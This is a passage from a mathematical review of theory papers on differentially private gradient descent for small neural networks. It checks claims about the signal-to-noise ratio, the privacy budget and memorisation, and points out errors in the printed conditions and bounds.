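up to logarithms, with a training time ηT of about γ²nε/√d. Here the width has an upper limit too, and at this training time it is again only a power of log n.

Wang, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization Risk Bounds for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks Trained by DP-SGD with Correlated Noise*, separate the contributions to the training loss. With independent noise and a fixed privacy budget, unfinished training contributes 1/(γ²ηT) and noise contributes ηT·md/(n²ε²), ignoring logarithms and the effects of batch sampling. The best training time ηT balances these terms, and their sum is then of order √(md)/(γnε). Since md is proportional to the number of weights p, this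 is the classical convex rate, which grows as √p. It reduces to √d/(nε) only because the width m is so small.

The upper limit on the width also has a geometric meaning. The noise moves the weights on a random walk, whose length grows as √(md). The proof needs the weights to stay near their starting point, where the network is almost linear, and this requires m to be at most of order

n²ε²/(γ²d(ηT)²).

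More data or a larger ε raises the upper limit on width, and doubling the training time cuts it to a quarter. Wang, Zhou and colleagues call a width of logarithmic size "essentially necessary" for private training. In their general theorem, though, the upper limit is a condition for the error bound to hold, so the theorem doesn't prove that wider networks must perform worse.

The limits also do not translate into practical widths. In the private theorem, the width m is proportional to log⁶(n/δ)/γ⁶. For n = 50,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the logarithmic factor alone is about 120 million. Wang, Zhou and colleagues measured margins between 0.02 and 0.10 on synthetic data, so the factor 1/γ⁶ multiplies this by at least 800,000. Their experiments used network widths in the tens or hundreds.

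Wang, Schuchardt and colleagues add clipping and batches to the analysis, but train only the first layer. If the clipping limit is below the largest gradient the network can produce, lowering it further has nearly the same effect as lowering the learning rate, so a higher learning rate makes up for it. Raising the limit above that largest gradient only adds noise and narrows the range of permitted widths. They also study correlated noise, in which each step subtracts a fraction of the previous step's noise so that successive draws partly cancel. At a fixed noise multiplier, this lowers the error bound and can permit wider networks. Correlated noise may require a larger multiplier to meet a fixed privacy budget, but for full-batch training they prove that some amount of correlation still gives a better bound than independent noise.

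In practice, Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that too much width can hurt private training. At ε = 2 on MNIST, the test accuracy of their networks peaked at a width of about 8 and at about 64 steps. Bombari and Mondelli found no such decline on MNIST, even with ten million weights. The two groups used different networks and controlled sensitivity differently. They also differed in tuning. Wang, Zhou and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed as they increased the width, while Bombari and Mondelli tuned it for each width and found that wider networks did best with fewer steps. A wide network that trains for as long as a narrow one keeps accumulating noise after it has learned most of what it can, so late stopping may explain at least part of the decline.

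## The proof that private training needs a strong enough signal

Neural networks usually learn their own features, but bounds for fixed or nearly fixed features don't account for this. Ding and colleagues analyse private training of a small network that does learn features. They start from a theorem by Cao and colleagues about ordinary gradient descent and add privacy noise to every gradient step. They conclude that private training requires a higher signal-to-noise ratio than ordinary training, but their proof supports a weaker claim.

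### The race between signal and data noise

Cao and colleagues use the two-patch data described above, and the activation function of their network is max(0, z)^q, with a power q greater than 2. Gradient descent changes a filter only by adding multiples of μ and of the data-noise vectors ξ_1, …, ξ_n in the training set. At any step, a filter for the positive class therefore has the form

w = w_0 + a·μ/‖μ‖² + Σ_i c_i·ξ_i/‖ξ_i‖².

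The starting weights w_0 are random, with standard deviation σ_0 in every coordinate. The signal coefficient a measures how much of the signal the filter has learned, and the data-noise coefficient c_i measures how far it has memorised example i. Both coefficients start at zero. Dividing by the squared lengths makes a equal to the change in w·μ since the start, and c_i nearly equal to the change in w·ξ_i, because the data-noise vectors are almost orthogonal to one another.

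This signal-noise decomposition reduces each filter to n + 1 numbers. In one step, a grows by

(η/(nm)) · ‖μ‖² · Σ_i |ℓ′_i| · q(w·μ)^(q−1),

where the sum runs over the positive examples and ℓ′_i is the slope of the loss on example i. For a positive example, c_i grows by

(η/(nm)) · ‖ξ_i‖² · |ℓ′_i| · q(w·ξ_i)^(q−1).

Negative examples push their c_i below zero instead, but only until the filter stops responding to them.

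While the weights are small, every |ℓ′_i| is close to 1/2, so each inner product grows at a rate proportional to its own value to the power q − 1. With q = 3, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Almost all of the time therefore passes while the inner product is near its starting value, which is about σ_0‖μ‖ for the signal and σ_0σ_p√d for the data noise. Up to constants and logarithms, the numbers of steps until each inner product reaches a size of about 1 are

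T_signal = m/(η σ_0^(q−2) ‖μ‖^q) and T_noise = nm/(η σ_0^(q−2) (σ_p√d)^q).

T_noise has an extra factor n because only one example pushes each c_i. Dividing the two times gives

T_noise/T_signal = n·SNR^q.

The network learns the signal before it fits the noise if n·SNR^q is above one. With q = 3, this requires more than 125 examples at an SNR of 0.2 and more than 1,000 at an SNR of 0.1. The starting scale σ_0 appears in the times for learning the signal and fitting the noise, so it cancels when the two are compared.

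Whichever kind of coefficient first reaches a constant size stays larger, because the network then starts to fit the training examples, the slopes ℓ′_i shrink, and the other kind hardly grows any more. Cao and colleagues prove that if n·SNR^q exceeds one by a logarithmic factor, training reaches any chosen training loss κ with a test loss of at most 6κ + exp(−n²). A misclassified example has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, so a small test loss also means few errors. If n·SNR^q is below one by a logarithmic factor, the training loss still falls to κ, but the test loss stays above a constant. Their theorems do not cover the narrow band between the two cases.

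The proof requires very high-dimensional data. For q = 3, d must be at least of order m⁴n⁴, which for 125 examples already means more than 240 million dimensions. The choice of activation function matters less. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extended this kind of result to the ordinary ReLU activation and to data with some wrong labels.

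### What privacy noise adds

Ding and colleagues keep the data, the network and the activation function, and train with noisy gradient descent. Each filter then also carries the sum of all past privacy noise:

w = w_0 + a·μ/‖μ‖² + Σ_i c_i·ξ_i/‖ξ_i‖² − η Σ_s b_s.

The update rules for a and c_i stay the same. Privacy noise affects a and c_i only through the inner products w·μ and w·ξ_i. These products are tiny early in training, so a little noise can change them a lot. If the accumulated noise pushes w·μ below zero, where the activation function is flat, the filter no longer learns the signal from the positive examples.

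To rule this out, Ding and colleagues cap the number of steps so that the accumulated noise stays smaller than the starting inner products. The cap follows from the privacy budget. One example contributes a gradient of length at most about (‖μ‖ + ‖ξ‖)/(nm) to a filter. For a fixed ε, the noise in each step grows as √T, so σ_b is of order √T(‖μ‖ + ‖ξ‖)/(nmε). Over T steps, the noise then changes w·μ by about η√T·σ_b·‖μ‖. Keeping this below the starting value σ_0‖μ‖ requires

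T ≤ σ_0·nmε/(η(‖μ‖ + ‖ξ‖)).

The same cap keeps the noise in w·ξ_i below its starting value. Private training has to finish the race before it reaches the cap, which falls as ε falls, while ordinary training has no such limit and can continue until even a slow race finishes.

Ding and colleagues arrive at two results, each with a pair of conditions that must hold by a logarithmic factor:

- The network learns the signal if SNR·nε and n·SNR^q both exceed one.
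- The network memorises the data noise if ε/SNR and 1/(n·SNR^q) both exceed one.

In both pairs, the quantity n·SNR^q determines which coefficient becomes large first. The condition containing ε ensures that this happens in time. The result on learning the signal assumes ε of at least 1/√n, and the result on memorisation assumes ε of at least 1.

### Whether privacy raises the required signal-to-noise ratio

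The claim that private training needs a higher SNR rests on the condition SNR·nε ≥ 1, which has no counterpart in ordinary training. It can raise the requirement only if it fails for some SNR that satisfies n·SNR^q ≥ 1. But at the lowest such SNR, which is n^(−1/q), and with the smallest ε allowed, which is n^(−1/2), SNR·nε is already

n^(−1/q) · n · n^(−1/2) = n^(1/2 − 1/q).

For q above 2, this is greater than one and grows with n, so any signal strong enough for ordinary training also satisfies the extra condition, apart from logarithmic factors.

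Ding and colleagues say that a lower privacy budget requires a higher SNR when ε lies between n^(−1/2) and SNR^(q−1). In that range, SNR·nε is the smaller of the two quantities, but both are above one. For example, at the corner of the range where q = 3, n = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and SNR = 0.1, both quantities equal 10. Ding and colleagues repeat the claim in their ICML 2026 abstract.

The printed condition is, however, weaker than what the proof needs. The race has to end before the cap, so T_signal must be no larger than the cap. Writing s for σ_0‖ξ‖, the typical size of a starting inner product with the data noise, and taking an SNR below one, this works out to

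nε · SNR^q · s^(q−1) ≥ 1,

up to constants and logarithms. The printed condition SNR·nε ≥ 1 would be enough only if σ_0‖μ‖ were about one. But σ_0‖μ‖ equals s·SNR, and the proof elsewhere requires s to be at most about one, so that the untrained network has small outputs.

This condition does depend on privacy, which can raise the required SNR. The table gives the lowest SNR that each condition allows for q = 3 and n = 10,000, with constants and logarithms set to one.

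| ε | Ordinary training, n·SNR³ ≥ 1 | Printed extra condition, SNR·nε ≥ 1 | Condition from the proof, s = 1 | Condition from the proof, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.0001 | 0.046 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 1.0 |

With starting weights as large as the proof allows, privacy does not change the required SNR at ε = 1 but raises it about fivefold at ε = 0.01. Smaller starting weights raise it further. In ordinary training, the scale of the starting weights, σ_0, cancels out of the required SNR because small starting weights slow the learning of the signal and of the data noise equally. In private training, slower learning takes more steps, and with a fixed privacy budget, more steps mean more noise per step.

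The printed conditions on σ_0 cause a separate problem. Ding and colleagues require σ_0 to be at least (nε)^(−1/q)/‖μ‖ and at most (nε)^(−1−1/q)/‖ξ‖, again up to logarithms. The lower limit is below the upper one only if

SNR ≥ nε.

The condition SNR ≥ nε means that with 10,000 examples and ε = 1, the signal would have to be 10,000 times as long as the data noise. At the smallest ε allowed, it would still have to be 100 times as long. Read literally, the theorem covers only signals so strong that ordinary training learns them easily. The condition also becomes easier to meet as ε falls, which is the opposite of the headline claim.

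The upper limit is probably a mistake in the conditions, because the argument that the signal coefficient reaches a constant size does not use it. If we drop it and keep only the requirement that s is at most about one, the range for σ_0 is nonempty when nε·SNR^q ≥ 1, which is the condition in the table's column for s = 1.

Even with these repairs, the theorem would only give conditions under which the network learns the signal. A network may also learn when those conditions fail, so the theorem would not show that private training *requires* a higher SNR. To prove that, one would have to find an SNR at which ordinary training succeeds and private training fails. Ding and colleagues have no such result. Their theorem on memorisation applies when n·SNR^q is below one, where ordinary training also memorises the data noise.

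Training past the cap need not favour memorisation either. Privacy noise is equally strong in all directions, so it changes w·μ and w·ξ_i in proportion to the lengths of μ and ξ_i, just as the random starting weights do. The accumulated noise might therefore act much like a larger σ_0, which speeds up both signal learning and memorisation. Shi and colleagues prove, for nearly the same model, that DP-GD can reach a lower test error than ordinary gradient descent when the SNR is low.

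The remaining result is a sufficient condition that is harder to meet under stronger privacy. For ε below one and s near one, the product nε replaces n, as if private training had only a fraction ε of the examples. A stronger signal compensates for this quickly because the SNR is raised to the power q. For q = 3, doubling the SNR allows an ε eight times smaller. This fits Ding and colleagues' practical advice to improve the features before private training, for example with a network pre-trained on public data. They also support the claim with simulations and CIFAR-10 runs, which do not depend on the proof.

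### The bounds on test loss

For the case in which the network learns the signal, Ding and colleagues print a bound on the test loss of order

κ + exp((nε)^(−1−1/q)),

where κ is again the training loss. The exponent is positive, so the second term is always greater than one. For nε = 1,000 and q = 3 it is 1.0001. A network that outputs zero for every input has a test loss of 0.69, so the printed bound is worse than no training at all. The version in their appendix, with exp(ε^(−2/q)), has the same fault.

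A minus sign has evidently gone missing. The last part of the proof concerns a new example whose data noise happens to have a large inner product with one of the filters. This has a probability of about exp(−1/s²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Inserting the printed upper limit on σ_0, which makes s at most (nε)^(−1−1/q), gives

exp(−(nε)^(2+2/q)),

which is tiny for any realistic nε. But this is the limit that leaves no room for σ_0 unless the SNR is at least nε. Correcting the sign therefore does not give a usable bound for weak signals. One would have to choose a different upper limit on σ_0, and any limit that forces s well below one makes the race longer and increases the SNR that private training needs.

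The bound also takes a small training loss κ for granted. In ordinary training, Cao and colleagues prove that the loss gets there. With privacy noise, the bound on the average training loss gains two terms, proportional to

ηdσ_b² + σ_b·m^(3/2)/‖μ‖.

The first term is the squared length of the noise, as in the classical convex bound. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that these terms may not be small, and assume a learning rate and run length that keep them small.

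That assumption conflicts with the rest of the theorem. At a fixed ε, σ_b² grows in proportion to T. Since T must be at least T_signal, which is proportional to 1/η, the learning rate cancels out of the lower bound on ηdσ_b². When SNR and s are at most one, ηdσ_b² is at least d/(mn²ε²). The theorem also requires d to be at least of order m²n⁴, which raises this bound to mn²/ε². With 1,000 examples, 10 filters and ε = 1, the bound is 10 million at any learning rate. Training may still succeed, because d is so much larger than n that nearly all of the noise lies in directions no training example uses, where it leaves the training loss unchanged. A sharper proof would have to separate those directions from the ones that affect the loss.

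Ding and colleagues prove that the test loss is at least 0.1 when the network memorises the data noise. With probability at least one half, the outputs for both classes on a new example are at most 1, which makes the loss at least log(1 + 1/e), or 0.31. The average loss over all examples is therefore at least half of that. A classifier that is right on every example by a margin of 2 has a loss of 0.13, so a test loss of 0.1 does not by itself imply any errors. The stronger reason to expect many errors is that the signal coefficient stays near its starting size, while the memorised vectors ξ_i are unrelated to new examples.

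Ding and colleagues state that this failure occurs regardless of the sample size and the privacy budget, but that holds only under the theorem's conditions. At a fixed SNR, adding enough examples raises n·SNR^q above one, and the theorem no longer applies.

The result also requires a large enough privacy budget ε. The proof uses ε/(1 + SNR), which is close to ε when the signal is weak, although the printed condition, ε/SNR ≥ 1, suggests that a weak signal permits a small ε. For q = 3, and with the unspecified constant set to one, ε has to be at least about 5. The result therefore means that a loose privacy budget does not stop a network from memorising data noise it would memorise without private training. This is unsurprising, because the noise added for privacy at such budgets has little effect on whether the network learns the signal or memorises the data noise first. Neither theorem applies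 when the signal is weak and ε is below one.

### A privacy guarantee that depends on the data

Ding and colleagues do not clip gradients, so they need another way to limit the sensitivity. The activation function does not limit it, because its slope, q·z^(q−1), has no upper bound. One example can contribute a gradient of any length if its inner product with a filter is large enough.

They instead show that, with high probability, all inner products stay below a logarithmic bound throughout training for data drawn from the model. While this bound holds, no example contributes more to a filter's gradient than a logarithmic factor times (‖μ‖ + ‖ξ‖)/(nm), and they set the privacy noise accordingly. Noisy gradient descent then satisfies the (ε, δ) inequality with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the training data, where β is small, for example 1/d. They call this a distributional guarantee.

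The weakness is that the probability β refers to typical data, whereas standard differential privacy covers every dataset. Adding β to δ would do little harm, because the theorem requires d to be at least of order n⁴, which makes 1/d far smaller than 1/n.

The distributional guarantee therefore doesn't cover someone with an unusual record. Suppose one example's data noise vector ξ is ten times as long as the others. Early in training, its inner product with a filter is typically ten times as large, which makes the slope of the activation function 10^(q−1) times as large. The gradient is also multiplied by ξ itself, which adds another factor of ten. For q = 3, this example's data noise contributes a thousand times as much to the gradient as a typical example's. Gradient noise that hides typical examples may not hide this one, although unusual people often have the most reason to want privacy.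 An attacker who can add records to the training data could also break the condition on purpose, because added records don't have to come from the data model.

The guarantee is also hard to interpret for real data. Photographs and medical records do not consist of a fixed signal and Gaussian data noise, so nobody can calculate β for them. Checking that the training examples are typical would not solve the problem, because the check depends on the private data and could reveal something about them.

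The stated sensitivity bound, of order (‖μ‖ + ‖ξ‖)/(nm), applies to the gradient of a single filter, but one example can affect all 2m filters in the trained network. The sensitivity of the whole gradient can therefore be larger by a factor of √(2m), or about 4.5 for ten filters per class. For the stated ε to cover the whole network, the privacy noise has to increase by the same factor. This replaces nε with nε/√(2m) in the sufficient condition for learning the signal.

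Clipping could repair the guarantee. If the clipping limit were slightly above the longest gradient that typical data produce, as in Bombari and Mondelli's proof for random features, the analysis of the race would still hold. The person training the network would have to choose the limit without looking at the private data and match the noise to it. In practice, engineers often choose much lower limits, so clipping changes many gradients. This alters the race, and Ding and colleagues' proof does not cover it. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) analyses feature learning under DP-SGD in a similar network.

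## The proof that privacy noise can lower test error

Ding and colleagues keep the accumulated privacy noise small enough that it barely moves the filters, whereas Shi and colleagues make it large enough to move them, which changes what the network learns. Shi and colleagues conclude that, on the same kind of data and with a similar network, noisy gradient descent can classify new examples well in cases where ordinary gradient descent memorises data noise and fails.

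Shi and colleagues published the result at AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026. They present it as an existence proof and chose the data, network and settings to show that privacy noise can raise accuracy in at least one case. They say their conditions on the signal-to-noise ratio are not meant to guide practice.

### What the theorems state

The data are the two-patch examples described earlier, and the network again has m filters for each class. The result covers signal-to-noise ratios in the range

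n^(1/q) ≤ 1/SNR ≤ min(√d/(Cm²), √n/C),

where q is a power of at least 3 in the activation function, C is a large unspecified constant, and the left-hand limit leaves out logarithms. The limit containing d never matters, because the theorem also requires d to be at least Cm⁴n², which puts √d/m² above n. Up to constants, then, the SNR lies between n^(−1/2) and n^(−1/q). With a million training examples this means 0.001 to 0.1 for q = 6, and 0.001 to 0.01 for q = 3.

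For this range Shi and colleagues state three results, each of which holds with high probability:

- Ordinary gradient descent brings the training loss down to any chosen level, but its test loss is at least 0.1 at every step.
- If the starting weights are also below a certain limit, the test error of ordinary gradient descent is at least 0.11 once it has memorised the data noise.
- Noisy gradient descent has a test error of at most 0.01 if the privacy noise has the right scale and training stops after about m/(η‖μ‖²) steps.

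Early stopping does not help ordinary gradient descent here, since the bound on its test loss holds throughout training. Cao and colleagues had already found that ordinary training memorises data noise when n·SNR^q is below one, as it is in this range. The new result is that privacy noise can change the outcome.

### How privacy noise helps the network learn the signal

The activation function is a Huberized ReLU. The ordinary ReLU is zero for negative inputs and equal to its input for positive ones. The Huberized version replaces the corner at zero with a smooth curve up to a threshold h:

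- zero for z < 0,
- z^q/(q·h^(q−1)) for z between 0 and h,
- z − h + h/q for z > h.

Its slope is (z/h)^(q−1) below the threshold and 1 above it. For q = 6, the slope is 0.03 at half the threshold and 0.00001 at a tenth of it, so the function is nearly flat near zero. A filter's gradient contains this slope as a factor, so a filter whose inner product with the signal is far below h learns the signal extremely slowly.

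At the start, a filter's inner products with the signal and with the data noise are both below h. The one with the signal is smaller, so the flat region slows the signal much more than the data noise. The quantity that decides the race in ordinary training splits into two factors:

n·SNR^q = n·SNR² × SNR^(q−2).

The factor n·SNR² is the ratio of the signal's gradient to the data noise's gradient at equal slopes, and SNR^(q−2) is the amount by which the flat region reduces that ratio. With a million examples, q = 6 and an SNR of 0.05, the product is 2,500 × 0.000006, or 0.016, so ordinary gradient descent memorises the data noise.

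Privacy noise removes the handicap by moving each filter on a random walk. After t steps, the noise has changed the filter's inner product with μ by a random amount with standard deviation ησ_b√t·‖μ‖. The noise is independent across filters, so some inner products rise and others fall. Once the standard deviation is comparable to h, at least one filter in each class has very probably passed the threshold.

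The privacy noise also changes the inner products with the data noise. These move even further because ξ_i is longer than μ, and every training example soon has a filter that responds to its data noise at full slope. The privacy noise thus moves both kinds of inner product onto the steep part of the activation function, where their starting sizes no longer affect how fast they grow, so it does not favour the signal directly. From then on, an active filter's signal coefficient grows by about η‖μ‖²/m per step and each data-noise coefficient by about η‖ξ_i‖²/(nm). The ratio of the signal rate to the data-noise rate is n·SNR², which is well above one because 1/SNR is at most √n/C.

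The signal coefficient of an active filter reaches a size of about 1 after

T = m/(η‖μ‖²)

steps. After that the network fits the training examples better, their gradients shrink, and the signal grows only logarithmically. The accumulated privacy noise keeps growing as √t and would eventually outweigh the signal, so training has to stop before then.

### The noise scale and the privacy budget

The largest tolerable σ_b follows from how the trained network responds to a new example. The proof guarantees only one active filter per class, and the network averages over m filters, so the signal contributes at least about 1/m to the output. The new example's data noise has an inner product of about ησ_b√T·σ_p√d with the privacy noise in a filter. Shi and colleagues require this to be a small fraction of 1/m. Setting the two equal, inserting T and leaving out constants gives, for an SNR below one,

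σ_b = SNR/√(ηm³).

When privacy noise is the main disturbance, the same proof bounds the test error by an exponential whose exponent is proportional to 1/σ_b². Halving σ_b would quadruple the exponent and lower a bound of 0.01 to 10⁻⁸. More noise therefore helps only until it has moved filters past the threshold, after which it raises the bound. The method works only if the accumulated noise along μ ends up between h and SNR/m.

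With T and σ_b known, the formula for ρ from the first section gives the privacy cost. For an SNR below one, and again without constants, ρ comes to

A = m³/(n²·SNR⁴).

The learning rate cancels because a lower η requires more steps, in proportion to 1/η, but also allows σ_b² to rise in the same proportion.

The factor m³ is probably pessimistic, though Shi and colleagues do not prove this. Once the accumulated noise is well above h, it should push nearly half the filters past the threshold instead of one. The signal would then contribute about 1 to the output instead of 1/m, σ_b could be m times as large, and A would fall by a factor of m².

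The last step, from A to ε, contains a mistake. Shi and colleagues use Mironov's conversion with δ/2 in place of δ, since the other half covers the chance of an unusually long data-noise vector, and choose λ = 1 + 1/A. This gives

ε = 1 + A + A·log(2/δ).

They state the result as a constant times A·log(2/δ), without the 1. When A is small, no constant factor can make up for the missing term, and their choice of λ never yields an ε below one. The best λ instead gives

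ε = A + 2√(A·log(2/δ)).

This is smaller than one when A is small enough, but it shrinks only as √A, whereas the printed formula shrinks as A. The table shows the difference for a million examples, ten filters per class, q = 6 and δ = 10⁻⁷, with all constants set to one.

| SNR | A | ε with the best λ | ε from the printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,260 | 16,800 |
| 0.0056 | 1.0 | 9.3 | 17 |
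| 0.016 | 0.015 | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.00016 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.026 | 0.0002 |

At an SNR of 0.05, the corrected ε is about 0.10, over thirty times the printed value. That is still a very strong privacy guarantee, so the correction does not invalidate the claim that training can achieve both low test error and privacy.

The budget does restrict the range of signals, however. Shi and colleagues say that the limit 1/SNR ≤ √n/C ensures a good privacy guarantee. At an SNR of 1/√n, though, A equals m³, which is 1,000 here. For A to be below one, the SNR has to exceed

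m^(3/4)/√n,

or 0.0056 in the example, and ε = 1 takes an SNR of about 0.016. For q = 3 the range ends at 0.01, where ε is still 2.7.

Two details of the proof make these figures somewhat optimistic. The proof requires the number of filters m to be at least of order log(nT/δ), which is about 30 in the example even without the factor T. Using 30 filters instead of ten raises ε at an SNR of 0.05 from 0.10 to 0.54. The proof also treats two datasets as neighbours if one example is replaced by another, but its sensitivity bound counts the gradient of only one of the two examples. Counting both could double the sensitivity, which would raise ε from 0.10 to about 0.21 for ten filters.

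The dimension is a greater obstacle to applying the theorem. The theorem requires d to be at least of order m⁴n², which is 10¹⁶ here. At four bytes per number, a single patch would take up 40 petabytes. The threshold h can also be at most about SNR/m, and d must be at least m²n²/h², so d must be at least about m⁴n²/SNR², or 4 × 10¹⁸.

The proof requires such a large d partly because one of its bounds is loose. To reach m⁴n², Shi and colleagues add up the lengths of the n memorised data-noise vectors as if they all pointed the same way. The vectors are nearly orthogonal, so their sum is shorter by a factor of about √n, and that requirement alone could fall to m⁴n, or 10¹⁰. Their simulations use only 2,000 dimensions, so the effect may not need a very large d.

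Shi and colleagues also prove that noisy gradient descent can reach an arbitrarily low training loss, but this guarantee requires many more steps than the private run that reaches low test error. The noise accumulated over all those steps must stay below a constant, so σ_b must be smaller. With more steps and less noise, the budget formula gives a ρ of at least about m³ divided by the square of the target loss. For ten filters and a training loss of 0.1, this is 100,000, which offers no meaningful privacy.

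### Whether the theorems apply to the same network

A comparison between ordinary and noisy gradient descent is only informative if both start from the same weights and use the same learning rate. The theorem on ordinary gradient descent requires η to be at most about 1/(σ_p²d), which equals SNR²/‖μ‖². The one on noisy gradient descent requires η to lie between

m³h²/(SNR²‖μ‖²) and m/‖μ‖².

With h at its largest permitted value, SNR/m, the lower limit coincides with the upper one. In the example with an SNR of 0.05, noisy gradient descent would then need a learning rate 4,000 times as high as the theorem on ordinary gradient descent allows. A shared learning rate exists only if

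h ≤ SNR²/m^(3/2),

or about 0.00008 in the example.

The proof needs a lower limit on η because it requires the noise to carry a filter past h within a constant number of steps. This requirement is probably stricter than necessary. The argument seems to work as long as the filter gets past h within a constant fraction of the whole run, which happens at any learning rate if h is below SNR/m. If so, the gap between the two learning rates comes from the proof rather than the training methods.

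If the example uses the smaller threshold, with ‖μ‖ = 1 (so the data noise has length 20) and η = 0.0025, the formulas give σ_b = 0.032 and T = 4,000. A single step of privacy noise changes a filter's inner product with μ by about 0.00008, just enough to reach h. After 4,000 steps, the accumulated privacy noise has an inner product of about 0.005 with μ and about 0.1, or 1/m, with a new example's data noise. By then, an active filter's signal coefficient has grown to about 1.

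A range of starting weights also satisfies both theorems if d is large enough. Because the theorem on ordinary gradient descent requires a larger d when h is smaller, d now has to be around 10²⁸. Even at the largest starting weights that theorem permits here, ordinary gradient descent takes about six billion steps to memorise the data noise. Privacy noise therefore also makes training much faster, mainly because the untrained filters start so far down the flat part of the activation function.

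The bound of 0.11 on test error fails this check. It requires the starting weights to satisfy

σ_0 ≤ c/(m‖μ‖√d)

for a small constant c, while the theorem as a whole requires σ_0 to be at least of order n/(σ_p d). Both can hold only if

1/SNR ≥ nm,

up to constants and logarithms. But the range in which noisy gradient descent succeeds ends at 1/SNR = √n/C. In the example, the lower limit on σ_0 is 500,000 times the upper one. So the bounds of 0.11 and 0.01, which together make the result look so clear, never apply to the same data.

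This leaves only a lower bound of 0.1 on test loss for ordinary gradient descent, which, like the same bound for Ding and colleagues' network, does not by itself imply any errors. The privately trained network may also have a test loss above 0.1. The proof guarantees only that its outputs have a margin of about 1/m, and a margin of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.64. Shi and colleagues prove no upper bound on its test loss at the stopping time, so they have not proved that noisy gradient descent beats ordinary gradient descent on test error or test loss within the stated range.

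The claim about test error is nevertheless very likely true. As long as the signal coefficient stays near its starting size, a filter's inner product with a new example's data noise is about 1/SNR times its inner product with the signal. The flat part of the activation function raises this ratio to the power q. For an SNR of 0.05 and q = 6, the data noise has 64 million times as much influence on the output as the signal. Since the data noise is unrelated to the label, the test error should be close to one half. The upper limit on σ_0 comes from a technical step in which Shi and colleagues shift the new example's data noise slightly towards a memorised vector, and they expect a better proof could relax this limit. In their simulations, ordinary gradient descent misclassified about a quarter of new examples at the lowest SNR.

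### Larger starting weights instead of noise

If the difficulty is that the filters start on the flat part of the activation function, privacy noise is not the only remedy. One could simply start them further up. For some filters to begin past the threshold, σ_0‖μ‖ has to be at least about h. For the starting weights not to disturb the classification of new examples, σ_0σ_p√d has to be at most about 1/m, which means that σ_0‖μ‖ is at most SNR/m. Suitable starting weights therefore exist whenever

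h ≤ σ_0‖μ‖ ≤ SNR/m.

The same two limits apply to the accumulated privacy noise along μ. Noisy gradient descent already needs h to be below SNR/m, and this condition guarantees that the lower limit is below the upper one. In the example, σ_0‖μ‖ could be anywhere from 0.00008 to 0.005.

With such starting weights, ordinary gradient descent should learn the signal at full slope from the first step. The rest of the argument for noisy gradient descent still applies with the privacy noise set to zero. The signal outgrows the data noise by a factor of n·SNR², the signal coefficient reaches about 1 after m/(η‖μ‖²) steps, and the test error is low. The theorem on ordinary gradient descent does not rule this out, because it assumes starting weights small enough to keep every filter below the threshold.

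So privacy noise has a proven advantage only over gradient descent with badly chosen starting weights. Shi and colleagues do not compare it with gradient descent whose starting weights are tuned as carefully as σ_b, and tuning those weights takes the same knowledge of the signal and the data noise as choosing σ_b. The noise may still help someone who has to add it for privacy and has set the starting weights too small, since it can make up for that mistake.

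The ordinary ReLU avoids the problem because its slope is 1 for every positive input. Kou and colleagues proved that gradient descent without privacy noise then reaches low test error if n·SNR⁴·d exceeds a constant. Their network does memorise data noise, but this does little harm in high dimensions. The signal coefficient is about n·SNR² times as large as a memorised one, while the combined effect of all n memorised vectors on a new example is only about √(n/d) times one memorised coefficient. The signal therefore has the larger effect if n·SNR² exceeds √(n/d), which is equivalent to the condition on n·SNR⁴·d.

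The theorem of Kou and colleagues requires n·SNR² to be below a constant, so it does not cover the range studied by Shi and colleagues, where n·SNR² is above one. But a stronger signal should make the task easier, so there is little reason to think that a network with the ordinary ReLU would need privacy noise in that range. The benefit of the noise seems to depend on combining a nearly flat activation function with very small starting weights.

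### How far the result conflicts with Ding and colleagues

Ding and colleagues state that when ordinary training memorises data noise, private training does too, unless ε is extremely small. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, describe a case where ordinary training memorises and private training learns the signal.

The "specific theoretical regime with moderate SNR" that Shi and colleagues cite in the longer version of their paper cannot fully explain the difference, because the memorisation theorem of Ding and colleagues covers the same signal-to-noise ratios. At an SNR of 0.05 with a million examples and q = 6, n·SNR^q is 0.016, which is in the range where Ding and colleagues predict memorisation for an ε of 1 or more, up to constants and logarithms. Different noise levels don't fully explain it either, because Shi and colleagues' argument also works with less noise than the maximum. In the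 run above, σ_b could be up to 63 times smaller and the noise would still reach the threshold. With σ_b reduced that far, ε would be about 7.

The theorems differ in other ways:

| | Ding and colleagues, memorisation | Shi and colleagues, signal learning |
|---|---|---|
| Activation for positive z | z^q, which keeps getting steeper | slope rises to 1 at h, then stays constant |
| Input at which the slope reaches 1 (q = 6) | 0.70 | h, at most SNR/m |
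| Starting inner product with data noise, s | between ε^(−1/q) and 1 | below h |
| Accumulated privacy noise | no larger than the starting inner products | large enough to carry filters past h |
| Learning rate, for SNR below one | at most SNR²/‖μ‖² | between m³h²/(SNR²‖μ‖²) and m/‖μ‖² |
| End of training | before a cap that depends on ε | after about m/(η‖μ‖²) steps |

No network can satisfy both theorems' conditions on the starting weights, so the theorems do not contradict each other. For ε = 10 and q = 6, Ding and colleagues require s to be at least 0.68. In the example, Shi and colleagues require it to be below h, which is at most 0.005.

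The outcomes differ because of the activation function. Up to an input of 0.70, z⁶ is identical to a Huberized ReLU with h = 0.70, so Ding and colleagues' network also has a flat region. But that region is far wider than SNR/m, or 0.005, the maximum width for which Shi and colleagues' argument works. To raise a filter's inner product with the signal to 0.70, the privacy noise would have to be so strong that its inner product with a new example's data noise was about 14. The privacy noise would overwhelm the signal long before it was strong enough to help the network learn the signal.

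Privacy noise as weak as Ding and colleagues assume would presumably not help in Shi and colleagues' network either. The filters start below h, and privacy noise smaller than their starting inner products would leave them there, so the network would memorise the data noise as it does without privacy. Whether private training memorises the data noise therefore depends on whether the privacy noise can move filters off the flat part of the activation function without overwhelming the signal. This rules out the general claim that memorisation in ordinary training always carries over to private training, but it does not rule out the theorem behind that claim.

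On the signal that private training needs, the two analyses are closer than their conclusions suggest. Inserting A into the corrected formula for ε and assuming that ε is small turns Shi and colleagues' requirement into

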